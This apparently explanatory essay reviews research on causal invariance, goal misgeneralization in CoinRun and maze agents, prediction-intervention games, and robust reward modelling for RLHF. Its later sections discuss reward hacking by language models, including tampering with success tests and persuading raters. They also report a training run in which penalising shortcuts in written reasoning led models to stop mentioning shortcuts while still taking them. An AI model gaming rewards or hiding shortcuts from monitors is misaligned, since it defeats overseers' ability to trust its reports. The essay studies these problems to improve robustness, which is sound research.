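Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But small variations don't always work. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on the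 location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

Langosco and colleagues say only that learning invariant predictors might help, so this translation of CoinRun into Peters's terms is our inference. The outcome is the reward, and two inputs record whether the agent has reached the coin and whether it has reached the right-hand end of the level. The environments are groups of levels that differ in difficulty, so the average reward differs between groups and the empty set of inputs fails the invariance test.

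| Inputs | Coin always at the right end | Levels with a moved coin added |
|---|---|---|
| none | fails | fails |
| coin | passes | passes |
| right end | passes | fails |
| coin and right end | passes | passes |
| In every set that passes | nothing | coin |

In the original levels, both inputs predict the reward perfectly, so Peters's method would select neither. A trained network cannot abstain, because it has to move somewhere, so it follows whichever goal is easier to learn. Once there are levels where the agent can reach the right end without the coin, the right end no longer predicts the reward reliably, and the method would select the coin. Applying the method this way assumes that someone has already defined "coin" and "right end" as variables, which pixels do not provide.

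### Training where the agent does worst

Moving the coin worked because Langosco and colleagues already knew what the agent had confused it with. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) look for a method that doesn't require this knowledge. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly in it and still fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C. Levels where the coin is away from the wall are typical examples.

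Their first theorem shows why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may stop at this agent. If 90 percent of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same agent loses more than 0.45 on average.

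The alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return in that level. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the optimum for this objective, the agent is within ε of the best possible return on any distribution of the available levels. An agent that sees the whole of each level could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Being within ε of that minimum means regret is at most ε in every level. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound is looser.

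Using regret instead of return matters because some levels are impossible to solve. An adversary that selected levels for low returns could fill training with mazes that have no route to the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing about its goal from them.

The experiments used three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. In two of the games, ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced the wrong goal until the share was about 10 percent. In the third, it produced the right goal at 1 percent. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1 percent. The most advanced of these methods, which also makes random edits to levels, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, provided it knew the best possible return in each level.

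The best possible return is usually unknown, so the method has to estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved so far. This failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests and gets a reward only for the chests. The distinguishing levels contain few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return in them by chance, which made the estimated regret misleading. The advanced method did worse than ordinary training in this game. The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, and none could help when such levels never occurred and the edits could not create them.

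Peters and his colleagues also reason about worst cases, so the two approaches are related, though neither group makes the comparison. Christiansen and colleagues start from a fixed dataset and use causal assumptions to work out what will happen under unseen interventions. Minimax regret training needs no causal assumptions because it can generate the difficult cases and try them, but it needs a correct reward in every one. These requirements are reasonable in a maze, but for an agent working in a company or a hospital, a developer may be unable to simulate the important cases or specify the right reward.

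### Invariant policies

Peters himself has moved towards studying agents with *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021), which he co-authored. The paper studies a system that makes one decision at a time. The system observes some inputs, chooses an action and receives a reward, and it has to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from records of past decisions. The goal is the highest expected reward in the worst environment, and the paper mentions that other researchers have proposed worst-case objectives to prevent catastrophic events.

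Their example has a hidden variable U that determines which of two actions is better. One action adds U to the reward and the other subtracts it. The system observes X1 but not U, and in training X1 equals U plus noise. If U and the noise are normal with variance 1, choosing the first action whenever X1 is positive gains about 0.56 on average. If X1 is minus U plus noise in a new hospital, the same policy loses 0.56 on average. For a policy that ignores X1, the average effect of U on the reward is zero in both settings.

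The method tests which sets of inputs have an invariant relationship with the reward, then finds the best policy that uses only such a set. The past decisions may have depended on X1, so for the test Saengkyongam and colleagues resample the records to resemble decisions made without X1.

They prove that the resulting policy has the best worst-case reward under several assumptions. The reward equation must be the same everywhere, an invariance found in the observed environments must hold in the others, and all hidden variables must affect the reward directly. As in Christiansen and colleagues' theorem, the possible environments must also include some that remove confounding. If the last two conditions fail, the policy still does at least as well as always taking the same action, in every environment. In simulations, its worst-case regret stayed bounded as the test environments moved away from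 the training ones, while the regret of a policy that also used X1 did not.

The paper also proves that if there are no hidden variables, invariance isn't needed, and pooling the data is enough to find the best policy. This helps explain CoinRun, though the connection is an inference. The coin is visible, so nothing that matters is hidden, and adding levels with a moved coin was enough without labelling them as a separate environment. Invariance should be more useful for something like drug dosing, the paper's own application, where the hidden variables are genetic and the environment is the continent where the data were collected. But the theory covers single decisions with given variables, so it does not yet cover an agent that sees pixels and plans many steps ahead.

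### Can models learn causes from passive data?

Large language models first learn to predict text, without taking actions. Some alignment researchers have argued that this may leave causal errors in place however much data there is. Suppose a model predicts whether a street is wet from whether people are carrying umbrellas, but can't tell which city it is looking at. Rain accounts for 90 percent of umbrella use in one city and 20 percent in the other, where people mostly use umbrellas against the sun. If the training data contain equal numbers of umbrellas from each city, the best prediction is a 55 percent chance of a wet street, which is wrong in both cities, and more data in the same proportions won't change it. A model that acted on the correlation might also treat umbrellas as a cause of wet streets and hand them out to make the streets wet.

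The researchers worry most about such a model once it starts to act, because its actions create situations unlike the training data. If it has also misidentified what its goal consists of, it might competently pursue the wrong thing.

There are two good replies. First, text contains a lot of information about causes, including reports of experiments, and people also learn most of their science by reading. Text also often indicates which city it is about, so the hidden variable is at least partly observable. Second, developers go on to train these models by letting them act and rewarding the results, which should correct many of the errors.

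Good performance on benchmarks with new domains is weaker evidence for the first reply than it seems. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that large models' apparent success on such benchmarks often comes from contamination, meaning that the training data already included similar material. Wide coverage is still useful, as moving the coin was, but it doesn't tell us how a model will behave in a domain that the data do not cover.

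The CoinRun agent is a counterexample to any strong version of the second reply. It learned entirely by acting, and still learned the wrong goal because its training never separated the coin from the wall. Acting corrects an error only if the agent meets enough situations where the error matters and is rewarded correctly in them. The reward is a particular concern for language-model agents. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of a correct result instead of a completed task, and that even a small difference between the two can affect many later actions in a long task. One remedy is to score each step of the model's reasoning, but the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and, according to the review, does not show that such scoring can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective.

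The replies are therefore more convincing about knowledge than about goals. A model can learn from a book that umbrellas do not cause rain. But even if the CoinRun agent had known that the coin and the wall are different things, it would not have known which to pursue, because its rewards in training were the same either way.

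## Predictors that someone tries to game: the light-tunnel case

In most of the settings so far, conditions changed for reasons unrelated to the predictor. A sensor goes bad whether or not anyone uses it to make predictions. But people who know how a predictor works may change its inputs to get the result they want.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies this problem as a two-player game. The leader publishes a predictor. The follower examines it, then intervenes on some of the inputs to serve its own aim, which may not be to harm the leader. The leader wants a small prediction error after the follower has acted. The leader knows which inputs the follower can change, but may know little about what the follower wants.

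Their example is a car insurer that sets premiums by the predicted probability of a claim. Suppose the predictor uses the car's colour and number of safety features, which both correlate with claims. Installing more safety features lowers both the prediction and the real risk. Choosing a different colour may also lower the premium, but it doesn't change the customer's chance of making a claim.

Something similar happens with credit scores in the United States. For $1,000 to $2,000, some companies add an applicant as an authorised user on a stranger's credit card account. The stranger's good history then appears in the applicant's record, although the applicant is no more likely to repay a loan. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28 percent of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category. Leaving these accounts out would not significantly change the score's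 overall accuracy, but would make it less accurate for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. FICO, the credit-score developer, announced in 2007 that it would leave them out. After warnings that this might break lending rules, it reduced their weight instead.

### Why direct causes are hard to game

In the running example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, and the predictor 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2 has an error of 0.2. A follower who adds 2 to X2 raises the prediction by 1.6 without changing Y, and the error rises to 2.76. The same change to X2 has no effect on a predictor that uses only X1. The follower can raise that prediction by adding 2 to X1, but Y also rises by 2, so the error stays at 1.

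The same reasoning applies to any predictor built only on direct causes. Changing an effect of the outcome does not change the prediction, so a follower who wants a better prediction has to change something that also affects the outcome. As before, this holds only if nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. The prediction error can still vary if the outcome's noise depends on the direct causes, because the follower may push them to values where the outcome is harder to predict.

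### The stable blanket

Using only direct causes wastes information if the follower cannot directly manipulate some of the outcome's effects. Suppose the running example has another effect of Y, X3 = Y + noise of variance 1, which the follower can change only by changing Y. The predictor 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X3 has an error of 0.5, half that of X1 alone, and interventions on X1 or X2 do not change this error.

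To find all the inputs that are safe in this sense, we first remove every direct effect of the outcome that the follower can intervene on, along with everything downstream of it. The stable blanket then consists of

- the direct causes of the outcome,
- its remaining direct effects, and
- the other direct causes of those effects.

The last group helps us interpret the effects. For example, if X3 also depended on the temperature, knowing the temperature would let us correct for it.

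Kühne and colleagues prove that, among all predictors that avoid the removed variables, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest error under every intervention the follower can make. It is therefore at least as good as the direct causes under any given intervention. This does not guarantee that it does as well in the game, because the follower may respond to different predictors with different interventions. But they prove that it does at least as well as the direct causes against two common kinds of follower.

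One is an adversary who wants to make the leader's error as large as possible. The stable-blanket predictor is at least as good under every intervention, so it is also at least as good under the worst one.

The other follower wants a high (or low) average prediction and may face a penalty for its interventions, as insurance customers and credit applicants do. Both predictors use invariant sets, so under any intervention the average prediction equals the true average of the outcome. Each intervention therefore gives the follower the same payoff whichever predictor the leader publishes, so the follower has no reason to choose differently. The stable blanket is at least as good as the other predictor under whichever intervention the follower chooses.

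The ranking of the two predictors can reverse if the follower has a stranger aim. In one of the paper's examples, the follower sets X1 to 0 or 1, and Y is then 1 with probability 1/2 or 1/3, respectively. X2, an effect of Y, reveals Y perfectly when X1 is 1 and is always 0 otherwise. The follower wants the average *squared* prediction to be small. If the leader uses only the direct cause, the follower picks X1 = 1 and the leader's error is 2/9. If the leader uses the stable blanket, which includes X2, the more accurate predictions at X1 = 1 have a larger average square. The follower therefore picks X1 = 0, where X2 is useless, and the error is 1/4.

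### When no other predictor does better

The stable blanket can also be worst-case optimal among all predictors, including those that use the variables the follower controls. This requires strong interventions, similar to the confounding-removing interventions in Christiansen and colleagues' theorem. For every situation the follower can create, there must be another in which the stable-blanket variables have the same distribution but the removed variables add no information about Y. The stable blanket has the same error in both situations, and no predictor has a lower error in the second.

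In the running example, a follower who can replace X2 with pure noise meets this condition, but one who can only add a limited amount to X2 does not. In the second case, a compromise such as anchor regression may be better.

The condition can also fail because the follower's influence weakens as it passes from one variable to another. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which Y is a fair coin flip and the follower controls X2, an effect of Y. Another effect, X1, is an exact copy of Y when X2 is 0. When X2 is 1, the copy is wrong with probability p, which is below one half. X1 is downstream of X2, so the stable blanket excludes both and is empty. Its predictor always gives a probability of 1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both variables has an error of at most p(1 − p) whatever the follower does, which is 0.09 if p is 0.1. The stable blanket excludes too much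 here because the follower can barely disturb X1.

### Simulated followers

The simulations used five inputs. X1 and X2 are direct causes of Y, X3 and X4 are effects of Y, and X5 is an effect of X4. The follower can manipulate X4 but not X3. The follower was a pair of small neural networks that shifted X1 and X4 by up to a set amount, either to maximise the leader's error or to lower the prediction.

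One of the two simulated systems was linear, and its predictors were calculated exactly from its equations. The same equations give the following mean squared errors when the follower adds a constant to X4.

| Inputs used | Nothing added | 0.5 added | 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stable blanket | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All five | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A trained follower can increase the all-variable predictor's error even more, because it can choose a different shift for each case. The errors of the other two predictors stayed constant in the experiment, as the theory implies.

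In the nonlinear system, the leader had to learn its predictors from 50,000 observations, and all three became less accurate as the follower gained freedom. For the predictor that used the direct causes, the whole increase in error was estimation error. The best possible predictor from those inputs has an error of 0.16 under any intervention, but the follower moved the inputs to values where the leader's fitted network was inaccurate. For the predictor that used the stable blanket, about 80 percent of the increase arose instead because the follower moved Y into a range where X3 is less informative about Y.

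More training data made both invariant predictors steadier but did not stabilise the predictor that used all variables. So invariance removes one way to exploit a predictor, but a follower can still search for the predictor's estimation errors.

### The light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues then tried the game on a physical device, a light tunnel like the one in Kostin and colleagues' experiment. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines past three positions, each with an infrared and a visible-light sensor. The outcome Y is whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeds a threshold. The sensors at the third position also respond to a polarizer and a small infrared lamp, which the researchers adjusted according to Y, making the readings there an effect of the outcome.

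The leader had 10,000 observations from each of three training environments, in which the adjustment was absent, weak or strong. In the training data, a high infrared reading at the third position was a good sign that Y was 1. The follower's objective was a low average prediction. Its 49 candidate interventions all acted on the third position, and some reversed this association. It could query the device for 500 observations under each intervention. The researchers varied how many of the 49 the follower could choose from, up to the 24 closest to a reference setting, and measured the leader's error on 500 further observations.

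The follower could game only the predictor that used all the variables, and could hardly move the average prediction of the others. When the follower had many interventions to choose from, the all-variable predictor also had the largest error.

The experiment also showed that a causal graph can easily be wrong. The tunnel's published documentation only partly describes which variables influence which. If it were complete, the sensor readings would be independent of one another given the lamp's colour setting, and the stable blanket would contain only that setting. Tests on the training data rejected this independence in most cases. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause such as background light. If they are right, the readings at the second position carry extra information about Y that the follower cannot alter, and they belong in the stable blanket.

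A method that did not use the graph found this larger set. It tested all 128 subsets of the seven inputs for invariance, then kept the invariant ones that predicted best. This left one subset, the lamp's settings and the two sensors at the second position. The predictor using it had the lowest error once the follower could choose from at least five interventions. The wrong graph made the leader's predictor less accurate here, but no easier to game. A graph that wrongly implied that the follower could not affect a sensor could be more harmful.

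This success depended on the choice of training environments, which varied the same two sensors that the follower later attacked. The data therefore showed that those sensors were unreliable. If the follower had been able to alter a sensor that never varied in training, the training data would have provided no basis for rejecting it with the invariance test.

### A language model as the follower

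Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when the scores rise but the answers do not improve.

This resembles a prediction-intervention game, with the reward model's developer as leader and the language model as follower. Kühne and colleagues do not discuss language models, so the comparison is our inference. The language model's aim closely matches that of the second kind of follower in the theorem on stable blankets, because language models are usually trained to maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty does not depend on the reward model. The theory's other assumptions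 are harder to meet.

The leader has to know which variables the follower can change. A language model writes the whole answer, so it can change any feature of it. No effect of the outcome can then be assumed safe from manipulation, and the stable blanket shrinks to the direct causes of people's judgments, which nobody can list. Some of those causes may also be undesirable. If raters like flattery, flattery is a direct cause of their preferences, and a reward model that relied only on direct causes would still reward it.

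Monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of shortcuts has a related weakness. Mentioning a shortcut is an effect of taking it, so the model can stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which penalising shortcuts in the written reasoning made unmentioned shortcuts more common.

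The assumption of **no intervention on the outcome** requires people to judge new answers by the same rule as the old ones. This is plausible for small changes in style. It fails if the model learns to persuade raters to use different standards, or if an agent can tamper with the tests that decide whether it succeeded.

Kühne and colleagues' results hold for answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Beyond that range, even a causal predictor needs an extrapolation assumption. This seems the most serious gap, because reinforcement learning favors high-scoring answers even there. In the simulation, a follower that could shift only two inputs by a limited amount still found the leader's estimation errors, and a language model has far more freedom to change its answers.

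### Separating causes from shortcuts in a reward model

The theory also needs named variables, and a reward model works with an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the prompt and answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a reward model, CausalRM, that tries to split this embedding into a causal part and a non-causal part. Only the causal part feeds into the score. Three further components shape the split:

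- An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original embedding from both parts together, so that neither ends up empty.
- A penalty limits how much information each part can carry.

This method does not compare environments as Peters's methods do, and it is not obvious why it should separate causes from shortcuts. Suppose longer answers tend to win in the training data. The adversary could then use length to predict preferences, so training should push length out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs length, which favours keeping it in the causal part, where it can affect the score. The penalty discourages this, but it penalises all information, spurious or not.

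The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. Yang and colleagues grouped answers to mathematics problems by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.14 for a version that did not split the embedding. For two methods designed to remove the influence of length, it was 0.12 and 0.09. Without the adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13, so the adversary helped in practice despite the argument above.

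Yang and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by inserting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" into answers. In the training data, they put it before 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones. In the test data, they put it before 30 percent of both. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points on test data from the same source and by 5.8 points on other datasets. It lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 1.7 and 1.1 points. This is good evidence that CausalRM can ignore a stock phrase, but little evidence about whether it would stop rewarding a model for agreeing with a user's mistakes, which is harder to separate from being helpful.

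Yang and colleagues also trained language models against each reward model. The table gives average results on two sets of mathematics problems. InfoRM limits the information in the embedding without splitting it, and GoalRM trains the embedding to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

| Reward model | Picks the better of two answers | Correct answers after training against it |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.9% |
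| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points worse than the standard reward model at picking the better answer, but the language model trained against it ended up about 19 points below where it started. The language model began producing incomplete solutions, often without a final answer in the required format, and the predicted reward diverged from its true accuracy. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may therefore be a poor predictor of what happens once another model is optimised against it. CausalRM's scores tracked true accuracy throughout training, although training lasted only one epoch.

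This does not prove that CausalRM has found the causes of human preferences. Yang and colleagues show that the reward-relevant part of the embedding is identifiable, up to an invertible transformation, if several conditions on the data hold. They assume that relevant and spurious features can be separated, and they acknowledge that recovering true causes from preference data alone is still an open problem. They also do not bound how much a language model could gain by searching for the reward model's remaining errors.
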